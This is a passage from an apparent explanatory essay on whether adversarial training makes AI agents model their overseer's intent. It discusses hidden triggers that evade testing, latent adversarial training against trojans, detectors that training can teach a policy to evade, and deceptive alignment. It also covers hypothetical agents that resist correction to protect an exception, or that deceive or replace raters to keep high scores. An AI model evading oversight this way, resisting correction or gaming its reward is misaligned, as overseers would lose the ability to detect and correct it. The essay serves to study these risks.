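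This counts against a pure patchwork, because ordinary training connected one general mechanism to several kinds of question. The argument for modelling intent needs training to do the same with a general understanding of what people want. But the connection was unreliable. When Feucht and colleagues took the model's internal result from months questions it had answered wrongly and copied it into a plain sum, the model gave the correct total 63% of the time. It had often added correctly and then failed to convert the total into a month.

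The two accounts of arithmetic may partly describe the same neurons. Considered alone, a neuron that responds to every sum ending in 4 looks like a rule of thumb, but together with neurons that respond to sums at other regular intervals, it could be part of an exact method. How much a network looks like a patchwork of heuristics depends on how many of its parts one considers together.

Heuristics can also generalise across different ways of asking a question. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave Llama-3 models the same sums as symbols, word problems and Python code, and found a compact set of neurons that all three formats share. When a model got a sum right in one format and wrong in another, copying the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction.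 If safety training works similarly, an attack rewritten as computer code may not count as a new kind of failure, and twenty clauses could cover more attacks than one might expect.

A network can also contain a sound mechanism and still make errors because a faulty one overrides it. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) investigates why language models with up to 7 billion parameters fail to balance parentheses in code. Some components predicted the right answer across a wide range of inputs, while others promoted wrong ones, and errors occurred when the faulty components had more influence. A steering method called RASteer raised some models' accuracy from 0% to around 100% without impairing their general coding ability. Training might similarly give the file-clearing agent a good representation of what the manager wants but leave the old filing rules in place, so that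 those rules still determine what it does on some drives.

### What grokking adds

Grokking is the clearest evidence that training can leave a partial solution behind. Varma and colleagues' task, addition with remainders after division by 113, has 12,769 possible sums. Earlier research, which *Convergent Evolution* (2026) summarises, found that networks trained on this kind of task come to place the numbers around a circle and add them by rotation. In the simplest version, the number $a$ sits at the angle

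$$\theta_a=\frac{2\pi a}{113}$$

and adding $b$ means turning by a further $\theta_b$. For 100 + 50, the turn goes once past the starting point and stops at 37, which is the correct remainder. One operation replaces thousands of stored answers.

So gradient descent can sometimes move in small steps from a list of memorised answers to a general rule. The rule can develop while the memorised answers still produce most of the model's outputs. This undermines the claim that patches always prevent training from reaching a better solution.

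These networks are weaker evidence that a pointer to the overseer's intent would replace a patchwork of twenty heuristics. Memorising loses in them because it becomes more complex with every example, whereas a patchwork becomes more complex only with each new kind of failure. If the kinds of failure run out early enough, the general mechanism never becomes the simpler option. Nikankin and colleagues also say it is unclear whether such findings extend to large general-purpose models.

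Incidental training choices can also affect what a network learns. According to *Convergent Evolution*, when models learn addition from scratch, the way their input divides numbers into symbols determines whether they develop the periodic features needed for addition by rotation. When every number is a single symbol, several strategies work, and the representation the model learns varies haphazardly with the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the parameters. If the optimiser can change how a network represents numbers, comparing the lengths of finished policies may be a poor way to predict what an agent will learn about its overseer.

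### An exception for a friend

Even an agent that has a pointer to its overseer's wishes may acquire exceptions. Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, imagines an AI system that starts out trying to do whatever its supervisor wants. As it learns more psychology, it realises how much the supervisor loves her best friend, and it begins to care about the friend too. It then considers that the supervisor might one day try to hurt the friend, and decides to help the supervisor with everything except that. The exception will probably never come up, but Byrnes concludes that the system is no longer corrigible, because it now has something to protect from its supervisor.

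He gives a starker example of an agent that does everything its supervisor wants but refuses to cause the extinction of Amazonian frogs. It might seem more than 99.9% corrigible, yet it would work against any attempt to remove the exception. At the rate used for the office drive, this exception adds 30 bits to a 2,000-bit pointer. The exception might also arise from the agent's own reflection after training, when no adversary is looking for it.

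Byrnes uses the example to argue against Christiano's claim that an approximately corrigible agent will help correct its own errors. Rohin Shah, one of the researchers behind the grokking study, replied that any goal can drift like this, and that an intelligent agent will know how to keep its goals stable. Byrnes answered that the agent might become dangerous before it learns how to do that. He admits that his story is made up and treats the AI system much like a person, but he thinks the same is true of the argument he is criticising. The example shows that a nearly corrigible agent may be unwilling to accept correction, but it gives little idea of how often training would produce such an agent.

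### Whether deference is unnatural

Yudkowsky gives a reason to expect this kind of trouble by default. In his 2018 exchange with Christiano, he called deference an "anti-natural" shape for cognition and compared it to believing that 51, which is 3 × 17, is prime. He thinks there could be a superintelligence that holds this belief, acts on it even at a cost, never reasons its way out of it and is otherwise entirely competent. Such a mind might have a fairly simple core. But training on examples that people had labelled as if 51 were prime would be very unlikely to find it, because nearly everything else a capable mind learns about arithmetic conflicts with that belief. He believes that almost any detailed way of thinking well similarly leads away from deference, and he points out that humans evolved by natural selection but don't defer to its "goal" of reproductive fitness.

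If he is right, training has to maintain deference even though the rest of the network's reasoning works against it, and local repairs are a likely way to do that. Yudkowsky expects gradient descent to produce something that mostly fits the labels but has "weird squiggles", like the failures that adversarial examples expose in image classifiers. He doubts that any feasible amount of computing power would remove them.

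The comparison with 51 is imperfect because learning more arithmetic exposes a false belief about a number, but no fact about the world refutes a desire to do what the office manager wants. Yudkowsky therefore has to show that deference conflicts with the way capable agents pursue goals, which is harder than showing that a belief conflicts with arithmetic.

Christiano replied that if a system's own actions lead it into strange situations, developers can train it on those situations and repeat the process as new ones arise. He agreed that this isn't enough when a single failure could dismantle the mechanism meant to correct it. But he wants only a model that never fails irrecoverably, which doesn't require matching a complicated boundary exactly. Such a model can keep a wide margin around anything irreversible, so that small errors about what people want do no lasting damage. Another participant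 objected that a system with a task as large as preventing nuclear war can't treat avoiding catastrophe as a separate part of the job, because avoiding catastrophe bears on all its reasoning.

Christiano's position on deference rests largely on intuition. According to Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano accepted as a reasonable account of his views, he believes that corrigibility has a simple core as well as a broad basin, and that people could easily impart this core to a powerful AI system. He also grants that corrigibility might be fragile or impossible to learn safely, in which case he would be much more pessimistic about his whole approach.

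A patchwork of heuristics could also keep a wide safety margin. For example, an agent that only ever moves files to a recoverable folder has one without any model of the manager. Christiano's reply therefore gives more support to the hope that adversarial training can make a system safe than to the claim that the system would become safe by modelling intent.

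## The case for a proxy that holds only where the adversary can reach

Like a patchwork, a policy based on a single rule can fail on a kind of input the adversary missed. Training changes a policy only in response to what it does on inputs the adversary can reach. If one policy follows the office manager's intent on every drive and another does so only on drives the adversary can stage, nothing in the training data favours the first. People who expect training to produce the first policy need another reason, usually that following intent everywhere is simpler.

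It might not be. Let $A(R)$ be the set of policies that agree with intent on every reachable input, and let $L(\pi)$ be the length of a policy $\pi$. The policy that follows intent everywhere, $\pi^*$, belongs to this set, so the shortest policy in the set can't be longer than $\pi^*$:

$$\min_{\pi\in A(R)} L(\pi)\;\le\; L(\pi^*)$$

A wider search shrinks $A(R)$, so the minimum rises or stays the same. The two sides become equal once every policy shorter than $\pi^*$ fails on some reachable input. Even a very thorough search may not achieve this, because a single shorter policy that fails only on unreachable inputs keeps the two sides unequal.

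In 2018, Christiano offered a rough model of how far an adversary's search falls short. Suppose the adversary needs $2^N$ seconds to find the $N$th failure. A year is about 31.5 million seconds, so a year of searching finds roughly the first 24 failures, and a thousand times more computing power adds only ten more. If a million copies of the file-clearing agent then work for a year, and ordinary use turns up failures no faster than the adversary did, they will reach about the 44th. Christiano expects worse, since the world is far more complicated than any training process.

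### Gated and ungated proxies

A policy can agree with intent on reachable inputs and depart from it elsewhere in two ways, and simplicity bears on them differently.

A gated proxy follows the manager's intent until its detector finds a sign that the adversary could not have made the input, and then it does something else. The detector and the other behaviour both take bits to specify. With the 2,000-bit pointer from the earlier example, a check on the date might add 30 bits and an instruction to wipe the drive another 20. On the earlier assumption that each bit halves a policy's chances, these 50 bits would make the gated proxy about $10^{15}$ times less likely than the plain pointer. A check for the factors of RSA-2048 could take far more bits. The number is 2,048 bits long, so unless the world model already contains it, storing it would more than double the length of the policy.

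An ungated proxy has no detector. It follows one rule everywhere, and the rule happens to match intent wherever the adversary can test it. Suppose the agent's rule is to keep any file that somebody at the firm would miss. On practice drives, the staff know what they have, so they would miss every file they need. After the agent has run the drive for ten years, nobody remembers what is on it, and people may need files they wouldn't miss until too late. The adversary can fill a practice drive with any documents, but it can't put a real office through ten years of relying on the agent. It might write a convincing imitation of such an office, but only if somebody thinks of the problem first.

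This rule can go wrong without anything added to it. If a pointer to what people would miss takes 1,700 bits and a pointer to what the manager wants takes 2,000, the proxy is 300 bits simpler. These lengths are invented, and the order could be reversed. A network trained on a lot of text about people may well already have a concept of what somebody wants, but have to build "what somebody would miss" from parts.

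Those who expect intent to win can also point out that a wide search leaves few short alternatives. If a rival concept had a one in ten chance of matching intent on each new kind of drive, its chance of matching on twenty kinds would be one in $10^{20}$. But this assumes that the kinds of drive are independent tests, and unreachable inputs often have something in common, such as a very long history or a technology that doesn't exist yet. A concept that differs from intent only on long histories will pass every test with a short history, however many there are.

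A gate makes a policy longer, which counts against gated proxies, but only as strongly as gradient descent favours short policies. A participant in the 2018 exchange described an agent that spends 99% of its thinking on being helpful and 1% on looking for signs that training is over. An agent that spent all its thinking on being helpful should score slightly better, but Christiano said he did not think this alone makes the bad agent unlikely. The gate also earns no reward in training, so something else has to explain why it exists. Somebody could plant it, or a deceptively aligned policy could work out when to change its behaviour. An ungated proxy needs no such explanation, because it is a rule that training never had reason to correct.

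### Inputs that are easier to recognise than to produce

The factors of RSA-2048 show that some inputs stay out of reach even for an adversary that knows exactly what it is looking for. Checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication, but someone given only 8,051 who divides it by each prime in turn will try 22 others before reaching 83. The gap widens quickly as numbers grow. RSA-2048 has 617 digits. A computer can check a proposed pair of factors almost instantly, but nobody has published the pair, even with methods much faster than trying each prime.

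An adversary could therefore read the file-clearing agent's trigger in its code and still be unable to write a document that sets it off. Once somebody publishes the factors, anyone can write such a document.

The other triggers that Hubinger considers in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* vary in how hard they are for the adversary to produce. The adversary can easily write a date of 2030 into a document, so that trigger survives only if the adversary doesn't think of it or if the agent checks the date against too many other details for a forgery to pass. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is harder than the factors of RSA-2048 in one respect. Mathematicians know that RSA-2048 isn't prime, so the adversary can at least show that it has factors, but nobody knows whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis exists. If the training process penalises the agent only when the adversary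 can demonstrate that a triggering input exists, the agent with the Riemann trigger escapes the penalty.

These cases show that no search over concrete inputs can rule out every gated proxy, however much computing power it uses and however well the adversary understands the policy. They don't show that such a policy is likely. A developer who worried only about cryptographic triggers could also overlook ungated proxies, which need no cryptography.

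### Training for one property and getting only that one

Yudkowsky made a related objection in 2018 under the name "X-and-only-X". A training process can reward a property X that is easy to verify. Developers usually want a system that does X and has no hidden effect Y, which is much harder to verify. He imagines asking an AI system for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. It is easy to run the program, check whether it solves cubes and count the moves. But the program might also vary its use of the computer's memory so that the circuits emit mobile phone signals, and scoring the program on solving cubes would not detect this.

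He concluded that when developers compete, a team that wants X and doesn't worry about Y can plug in the test for X and start training at once, while a careful team first has to solve new problems. He thought it very plausible that such difficulties would together add about two years to the careful team's work.

The objection is stronger against some hidden effects than others. A cube solver that also transmits phone signals is longer than one that only solves cubes, so a preference for short programs counts against it, as it does against a gated proxy. But sometimes a hidden effect is a by-product of the simplest way to do the task. An agent that clears space by deleting files people won't soon miss does what its training rewarded, but over ten years it also destroys things they need. No separate component causes the harm, so a simpler agent couldn't avoid it by leaving one out.

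Yudkowsky acknowledged that exactly imitating a trustworthy person would avoid the problem, because a perfect copy has only that person's properties. But he thought perfect imitation was harder than outperforming the person. If the copy only has to be good enough that people can't tell the difference, it may have any hidden effect that people can't detect. Christiano agreed and did not rely on imitation. He proposed that a more capable overseer, with some access to the agent's internal workings, judge whether an action has undesirable side effects, and that developers separately search for situations in which the agent is likely to do harm. He considered both problems hard, and said that proof that either was impossible would largely convince him that his approach was doomed.

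### What a million clean tests are worth

A developer may reply that an agent which has handled a million drives without a serious failure has earned some trust. Hubinger calculates how much. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent behaves acceptably on a single drive, and suppose that every drive, in testing and in use, is an independent draw from the same population. Before testing, treat every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After $n$ clean trials, the probability density of $p$ is

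$$(n+1)\,p^{n}$$

The probability that the next $m$ uses are all acceptable is $p^m$ averaged over this density:

$$\int_0^1 p^{m}\,(n+1)\,p^{n}\,dp=\frac{n+1}{m+n+1}$$

Subtracting this from 1 gives the probability of at least one failure in use:

$$P(\text{at least one failure})=\frac{m}{m+n+1}$$

With $n$ = 1,000,000 clean trials and $m$ = 10,000 uses, this is 10,000/1,010,001, or about 1%. If the agent goes on to clear 100,000,000 drives, it is 100,000,000/101,000,001, or about 99%. The same test results are reassuring only while the agent has had far fewer uses than trials, and a successful product soon has many more uses than trials.

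Hubinger calls the starting assumption conservative. It gives a failure rate between 50% and 51% the same initial probability as one between zero and 1%, and a developer with good reason to think that serious failures are rare could start from a lower estimate. The risk of disaster is also lower if one failure is survivable. If disaster takes two failures, its probability is roughly the square of the figure above, so 1% becomes about 1 in 10,000. But 99% only falls to 98%, so backups greatly reduce the risk for the agent with 10,000 uses and barely change it for the one with 100,000,000.

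The assumption that tests and uses come from the same population matters more. A gated proxy violates it by behaving differently on exactly those inputs that testing can't include, and then the formula gives no bound. An ungated proxy violates it if the world changes. Even a policy that can't distinguish tests from real use could fail at random, and its first failure might come after testing. Hubinger considers a policy that gains only if its first failure comes in use. Under its best strategy, it fails with probability $m/(m+n)$ once it has passed testing. With a million trials and 10,000 uses, this is again about 1%, though such a policy would have only a 37% chance of passing the trials.

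Adversarial tests have an advantage over a random sample of real use because they can focus on dangerous inputs. Christiano's criterion is that if a dangerous input exists, the adversary should be much more likely to find it in training than the agent is to meet it afterwards. For example, a thousand tests aimed at dangerous drives might achieve what would take a million random ones. To meet the criterion for inputs that nobody can build, however, the adversary needs some ability that an ordinary tester lacks.

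### Giving the adversary access to the agent's activations

One such ability is to read the agent's activations, the numbers its network computes internally as it processes an input. Christiano suggested that the agent and the adversary share parameters or activations. If the agent devotes 1% of its thinking to whether it is time to misbehave, the adversary can use that thinking to find situations where the answer would be yes. An adversary could take a very long time to guess that an agent is waiting for a particular date, but one that can read the agent's check for the date only has to write that date into a document.

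Christiano also thought the check would be visible, because gradient descent makes a part of the network capable only if that part does something useful during training. Intelligent misbehaviour must therefore use parts of the network that also run on ordinary training inputs, where the adversary can examine them. This argument is more plausible for a gated proxy with an elaborate plan than for one with a crude trigger, since an action such as wiping a drive takes little intelligence.

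Sharing activations with the adversary works less well in two cases. First, an adversary that reads "wait for the factors of RSA-2048" in the agent's activations knows the trigger but still can't produce it. Second, an ungated proxy contains no check to read. The adversary would find only an agent working out which files people would miss, and would have to recognise by itself that these can differ from the files people need.

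### Attacking with descriptions

In relaxed adversarial training, another of Christiano's proposals, the adversary doesn't have to produce the input. It submits a description, which Christiano calls a pseudo-input, such as "a drive that contains the prime factors of RSA-2048". An overseer then judges whether the agent would behave unacceptably on an input that fits the description. Christiano wants it to be easy enough for an agent never to behave unacceptably on any pseudo-input, and easy for the adversary to find a pseudo-input on which the agent does behave unacceptably, if one exists.

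Hubinger turned this into a penalty that training can reduce. Let $C$ be the event that the agent $M$ behaves unacceptably in a situation $x$ that it meets in use, and let $\alpha$ be the event that $x$ fits the adversary's description. Situations that fit the description and situations that don't both contribute to the probability of failure:

$$P(C)=P(\alpha)\,P(C\mid\alpha)+P(\text{not }\alpha)\,P(C\mid \text{not }\alpha)$$

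The second term can't be negative, so dropping it leaves a lower bound:

$$P(C)\;\ge\;P(\alpha)\,P(C\mid\alpha)$$

Every description therefore reveals some part of the total risk, and one that covers all the failures reveals the whole of it. The adversary looks for the description that makes the product largest. Since nobody knows the true probabilities, Hubinger replaces them with estimates $P_M$ from an assisted overseer, in the simplest case a person who can consult the model. This gives the penalty

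$$L_M=P_M(\alpha)\cdot P_M(C\mid\alpha)$$

The penalty is the estimated probability that a situation in use fits the description, multiplied by the estimated probability that the agent behaves unacceptably in such a situation. Suppose one drive in a million will contain the factors of RSA-2048, and the overseer thinks an agent would wipe such a drive with probability 0.9. The penalty is then 0.0000009, which amounts to about 90 wiped drives over 100,000,000 uses. A million practice drives without the factors would show no failures.

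An earlier version of the penalty depended only on whether the agent was unacceptable on the description, and it handled impossible demands badly. If the adversary may submit "a drive on which the agent destroys the archive", every agent fails by definition, including a perfectly good one. Christiano's solution is to allow descriptions such as "an input that contains X" but not descriptions that mention the agent's own misbehaviour. It is hard to say exactly where that line falls. Hubinger's version needs no such line, because its first factor for the archive description is the probability that the agent destroys an archive, which is close to zero for a good agent. But the overseer then has to estimate the entire risk without any help from the adversary.

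For the RSA drive, the overseer has to estimate what the agent would do on an input that nobody can show it. Hubinger is moderately hopeful that this is possible. A condition the agent can't test can't affect its behaviour, so the overseer only needs to consider conditions the agent does test, and an overseer who can consult the agent should know what those are. He also has the overseer assume the worst of any agent it can't understand, so it is unlikely to miss a dangerous one. But this also penalises good agents that the overseer can't understand, so training has to find one that is both acceptable and transparent enough to prove it. Hubinger considers this the most critical of his conditions. If no capable network can be that transparent, the penalty stays high for all of them and can't guide training towards an acceptable one.

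Another problem is that the overseer consults the model it is judging, so a bad model could give it bad advice. Hubinger suggests consulting an earlier version that developers already trust and checking often enough that the model can't change from acceptable to deceptive between checks. If a check finds a problem, developers can search the saved versions for where it began and retrain from just before that point.

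Descriptions are especially useful against ungated proxies. "An office where the agent has run the drive for ten years" takes one line to write, but the situation itself would take ten years to stage. The overseer still has to notice that the agent would then delete files people need, which requires a good understanding of both the agent's rule and the manager's wishes. The limit is now the overseer's judgement rather than the adversary's reach.

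### Attacking the activations directly

Latent adversarial training also avoids having to produce the input, and researchers have tried it on real networks, which they haven't done with training on descriptions. The adversary runs an ordinary input through the network up to some layer, then alters the activations there. It can make the file-clearing agent act as though it had just recognised the factors of RSA-2048, without having the factors, by making the change in activations that recognising them would cause.

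Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split a network into an early part $f$ that turns an input into activations and a later part $g$ that turns activations into an output. Training then solves

$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}\; L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

where $\delta_i$ is the change to the activations and $\epsilon$ limits its size. The only difference from ordinary adversarial training is that $\delta_i$ is added after $f$ and not before it. Not every pattern of activations results from some real input, so the adversary can reach internal states that no search over inputs would find. They expect this to make failures easier to find, because networks represent concepts more compactly in their activations than in raw inputs.

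They tested the idea with trojans, which are responses that experimenters plant in a network and that a trigger activates. A trojan is a deliberately made gated proxy. They planted eight in an image classifier. An added patch triggered half of them, and an ordinary feature already present in some pictures triggered the other half. They then trained the classifier further on clean images with no triggers, and tested it on the triggers and on 18 kinds of attack not used in training.

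Since robustness training often reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary images, they ran each method at several strengths and compared the trade-offs. By this measure, the improvement from latent training was 68% greater than that from ordinary adversarial training for both the unfamiliar attacks and the patch triggers, but only 1.5% greater for the triggers that were ordinary features. On a text classifier that detects descriptions of people being injured, the advantage was about 1% for both unfamiliar attacks written by people and trojans.

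These results are encouraging on unfamiliar attacks and mixed on hidden triggers. However, training the image classifier against small pixel changes usually made it more vulnerable to other kinds of attack. In some configurations, both ordinary and latent adversarial training also made a language model more responsive to its planted trigger, similar to the Sleeper Agents result. Widening the adversary's reach in one direction during training can therefore make a policy less robust in another.

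Later research has mostly aimed the attack at particular harms. In the targeted version, which *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes, the adversary steers the model towards a chosen harmful behaviour. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses it as a rival defence, with a harmless answer $y$ and a harmful one $\tilde y$ for each prompt:

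$$\min_{\theta}\max_{\|\delta\|<6}\; L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),y\big)-L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\tilde y\big)$$

The adversary makes the harmless answer unlikely and the harmful one likely, and training does the reverse. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) applies a similar method to stop models leaking private information, and adds terms to keep the model useful on harmless requests. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reduces the computation needed for the attack by using a smaller network that keeps only the most important neurons. All this makes the method more practical, but someone has to specify the harm first. The targeted version therefore loses some of latent training's appeal as a defence against unforeseen failures.

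*Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) tries to recover that advantage by leaving harms out of training. It trains on 66 statements about personality traits, where earlier latent training used between 500 and 4,500 harmful examples. The adversary alters the activations to make the model answer against the desired trait, and training restores the desired answer. Every harm therefore tests whether the trait generalises, and the paper claims that it generalises better. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026), which uses the same approach, suggests that changes made at this level may last longer than changes from training on inputs, because activations represent high-level concepts more abstractly. If so, a policy could behave well on inputs that no adversary ever produced. But an adversary could easily have written the harmful requests in a standard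 test, so success on them is only weak evidence about inputs an adversary can't reach.

Robustness to latent attacks is also impossible if the adversary can change the last layer's activations without limit, because it can then write in the harmful output directly. So $\epsilon$ has to be finite, and Casper and colleagues also kept each altered activation within the range that ordinary inputs produced. If the limit is too tight, the adversary may be unable to reproduce the activations that occur when the network recognises a trigger, particularly if that computation is spread over many neurons, while if it is too loose, training penalises the network for its behaviour in states it could never enter.

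A further difficulty is that latent training keeps the answer $y_i$ for the original input, whatever the altered activations now represent. This is right for a trojan, because the overseer never wants the planted response. But suppose the adversary alters the agent's activations so that it represents an office where nobody remembers what is on the drive. Training then rewards the agent for treating the drive as before, even though an agent that modelled the manager's intent ought to become more careful. Latent training is therefore better suited to the weaker standard of acceptable behaviour. A rule such as "never wipe the archive" remains correct under almost any alteration, whereas the best choice for an individual file depends on what the agent believes about the office.

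### When training targets the detector

Sharing activations and judging descriptions both depend on a way to detect that a policy would misbehave. Once training penalises what this detects, a policy can avoid the penalty by no longer misbehaving or by becoming harder to detect, and the penalty alone doesn't favour better behaviour over evasion.

A detector for hidden triggers is much more valuable for rejecting networks than for training them. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 candidate networks contain a hidden trigger and the detector flags 90 of them. If developers discard those 90, 10 of the remaining 910 networks are dangerous, or about 1%. If they instead train the 90 until the detector no longer flags them, half might lose the trigger while the other half keep it in a form the detector misses. Then 55 of the 1,000 networks are dangerous, or 5.5%, and the detector passes all 55.

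Christiano similarly warned that repeated selection using tools for looking inside networks might remove exactly the failures that people can understand and leave those they can't. He would train against such a tool only if he had a great deal of faith in it. He thought that a team at all unsure of its methods that found one potentially catastrophic failure should consider it a near miss and seriously rework the project.

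Hubinger accepted that training against a test of acceptability could produce a policy that only appears to pass, and called this one of the main concerns. He argued that the detector doesn't have to catch a policy that is already deceptive if it can prevent one from developing. Before a deceptive policy develops, the only danger is that gradient descent overfits to the detector's quirks, as it might with any other training signal. He hoped to solve this by having the detector enforce some condition that rules out deception and is easy to verify. That would help against gated proxies that arise from deception, but it does less about an ungated proxy, which can fit a detector's blind spots without deceiving anyone, just as the rule about missed files fitted the practice drives.

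## Policies that model the overseer without being guided by the overseer's intent

Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* uses an analogy from the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra, which compares the overseer to a child who has inherited a large business and must choose someone to run it. Some candidates sincerely want to help. Others want the child's approval and would make the business look healthy whether or not it was. Still others want the company for their own purposes and would behave well until they controlled it. Any competent candidate understands what the child wants, so testing for this won't tell the child whom to hire.

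The argument that adversarial training leads to modelling intent has a similar gap. Its premises may show that any policy that survives a thorough adversary represents what the overseer wants. But a verdict-modelling policy also has to represent the office manager's wishes, because her scores mostly follow them, and a deceptively aligned policy has to represent them to get through training. Both can use this knowledge without acting for the sake of her wishes.

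### When the labels contain the overseer's mistakes

The manager mistakes the engineer's instrument readings for junk. An agent that follows the manager's intent keeps the file and loses reward, so gradient descent adjusts it towards deleting the file. A policy that models her verdicts deletes the file from the start and loses no reward.

A single wrong label would do little harm, but a thorough adversary searches for wrong labels. An agent that already does exactly what the overseer wants on every drive loses reward only on the drives she scores wrongly. If she misjudges one drive in a thousand, a random sample of practice drives will contain about one misjudged drive per thousand, but a perfect adversary will find only misjudged drives. The better the search, the more often training penalizes the agent for correct behavior. By contrast, a policy that always earns the best possible verdict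 has the lowest possible loss on every input, so even a perfect adversary cannot remove it.

If an agent they otherwise trust keeps failing on one sort of file, developers could ask others in the office about the label before training on it. Once the engineer explains what the readings are for, the manager can correct her score to match her intent. This works for mistakes that further inquiry exposes, but not if everyone who might check makes the same mistake or if the harm appears only years later.

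The effect of the remaining mistakes depends on how regular they are. If the manager mis-scored one file in fifty at random, no policy could predict which, and every policy would lose about the same amount of reward. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, Yudkowsky argues that human raters instead err in regular ways that a learner can predict and describe compactly, so the best explanation of their answers includes their errors. The manager, for example, consistently undervalues files with meaningless names, and that habit takes few bits to represent.

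The earlier calculation about exceptions can therefore count against intent. Suppose that a pointer to how the manager will score an action takes 2,300 bits, 300 more than a pointer to what she wants, and that each kind of regular mistake costs the intent-modelling policy a 30-bit exception. After $e$ kinds of mistake the lengths are

$$L_{\text{intent}}(e)=2000+30e,\qquad L_{\text{verdict}}=2300$$

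The two policies are equally long at ten kinds of mistake, and the verdict-modelling policy is shorter when there are more. These numbers are invented, and the pointer to the manager's scores might be the shorter one from the start. Either way, thorough adversarial training favours her intent over the two-year rule for the same reason that it favours her verdict over her intent.

Yudkowsky adds that scores would be unreliable even if the manager never made an honest mistake, because an agent can also earn a high score by deceiving, corrupting or replacing the people who give it. An agent that destroyed the legal archive could keep its good score by hiding the loss. This limits how much the weaker standard of acceptable behaviour helps. The manager probably misjudges serious harm less often than clutter, but an agent that pursued high scores would have a reason to seek out the cases where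 she misjudges serious harm.

But he doesn't predict that training will produce a tidy verdict-modelling policy. The same list holds that training hard on an exact loss function doesn't give a system the inner goal of minimising that loss. Hubinger also doubts that a model would care about the reward signal itself. That term could mean the output of a formula or the contents of certain transistors. An adversary could expose a model that tracked the transistors by changing their contents without changing the manager's instructions. That wouldn't expose an agent that tracks the manager's judgement, because the manager also judges the test.

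### Telling a preference from a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to separate the manager's wishes from her errors. On their argument, the shortest account of her behaviour need not be that she wants useful files kept and sometimes fails to recognise them.

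They divide a person into two parts. The reward function $R$ gives a value to each action in each situation. The planner $p$ turns a reward function into a policy $\pi$, and it contains all the person's skill, bias and carelessness. The learner knows the person's policy perfectly, including what she would do in situations that never arise, and it has to find a planner and a reward function such that

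$$p(R)=\pi$$

Every reward function has some planner that satisfies this equation, such as one that ignores its input and always outputs $\pi$. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any preference.

Suppose the manager sorts through three files herself, keeping the payroll records and deleting an old lunch menu and the engineer's readings. Here are five explanations of her choices, each with what an agent would do if it accepted the explanation and acted on the wants attributed to her.

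| What she wants | How she chooses | What the agent would do |
|---|---|---|
| Useful files kept, junk deleted | Sensibly, except that she takes files with meaningless names for junk | Keep the payroll records and readings, delete the menu |
| Exactly what she did | She always does what she wants most | Keep the payroll records, delete the menu and readings |
| The opposite of what she did | She always does what she wants least | Delete the payroll records, keep the menu and readings |
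| Nothing in particular | By reflex | Anything |
| Useful files deleted, junk kept | As a sensible person with the opposite wants would, with the same blind spot | Delete the payroll records and readings, keep the menu |

All five fit her behaviour perfectly. The explanation that reverses her wants comes from putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function. If $-p$ is the planner that treats any reward function as its negative, the two signs cancel:

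$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi$$

Adding two minus signs takes very few bits, so this explanation is about as short as the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann prove this for any programming language that can express such basic operations briefly. They also prove that the explanations in which she wants exactly what she did, wants the opposite, or wants nothing are close to the shortest possible. Any explanation has to contain her policy, because applying the planner to the reward function produces it, and these three add only a short instruction to it.

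The sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong her biases are and when they operate. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human irrationality would have to contain many such details. This part of their case is a conjecture supported by informal arguments. But the result about reversed wants already shows that we can't distinguish what somebody wants from its exact opposite just by preferring short explanations. Penalising slow computations as well doesn't help, since the explanation by reflex runs as fast as the policy itself.

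If we apply the same analysis to the manager's scores, the explanation "she wants exactly what she did" becomes "she wants whatever she rewards". A verdict-modelling policy treats her this way. A wider adversarial search wouldn't correct this, because the learner in the theorem already has full information about what she would do in every situation.

The solution is to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People routinely agree about one another's wants and mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions. One example is the assumption that if the manager is dismayed to learn what a deleted file contained, the deletion was a mistake. Without that assumption, her dismay can't show that the deletion was a mistake, because it is just more behaviour to explain.

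Looking at how somebody reaches a decision can also help reveal their goal. In the paper's example, Alice has a strong poker hand that loses only if Bob holds one particular pair of cards, and Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls his bet. She might want the money and think, based on her cards, that she will probably win. Or she might want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, based on his confidence, that he will probably win. These goals are opposites, yet they lead to the same action. Her reasoning would distinguish them, but an observer who inspects it must already know which part represents her chance of winning, and this again takes assumptions that her behaviour doesn't supply.

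A network trained on human writing may absorb many of these assumptions and so learn the ordinary concept of what the manager wants. The theorem doesn't rule this out, but it does mean that simplicity and observations of the manager can't make training choose that concept over "whatever she rewards". Something else has to favour it, such as how the network stored human concepts before adversarial training began.

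An agent that knew exactly what the manager wanted might still not leave her in control. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an agent that only maximises an irrational person's reward function gains by overriding that person's decisions. The manager would delete the readings if left to herself, so an agent that cared only about her files would do better to lock her out of the drive. An intent-modelling policy is safe only if it also gives weight to her wish to make such decisions herself. Christiano's corrigible agent does this by acting on its overseer's preferences about how it should behave.

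### Three policies that pass every test

A deceptively aligned model pursues a long-term goal unrelated to the overseer's intent or her verdict, and behaves well in training to protect that goal. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* compares it with two other kinds of model, and Hubinger assumes that all three perform perfectly even in the limit of adversarial training. An internally aligned model has the overseer's goal written directly into it. A corrigibly aligned model has a pointer to whatever the overseer wants, which makes it an intent-modelling policy.

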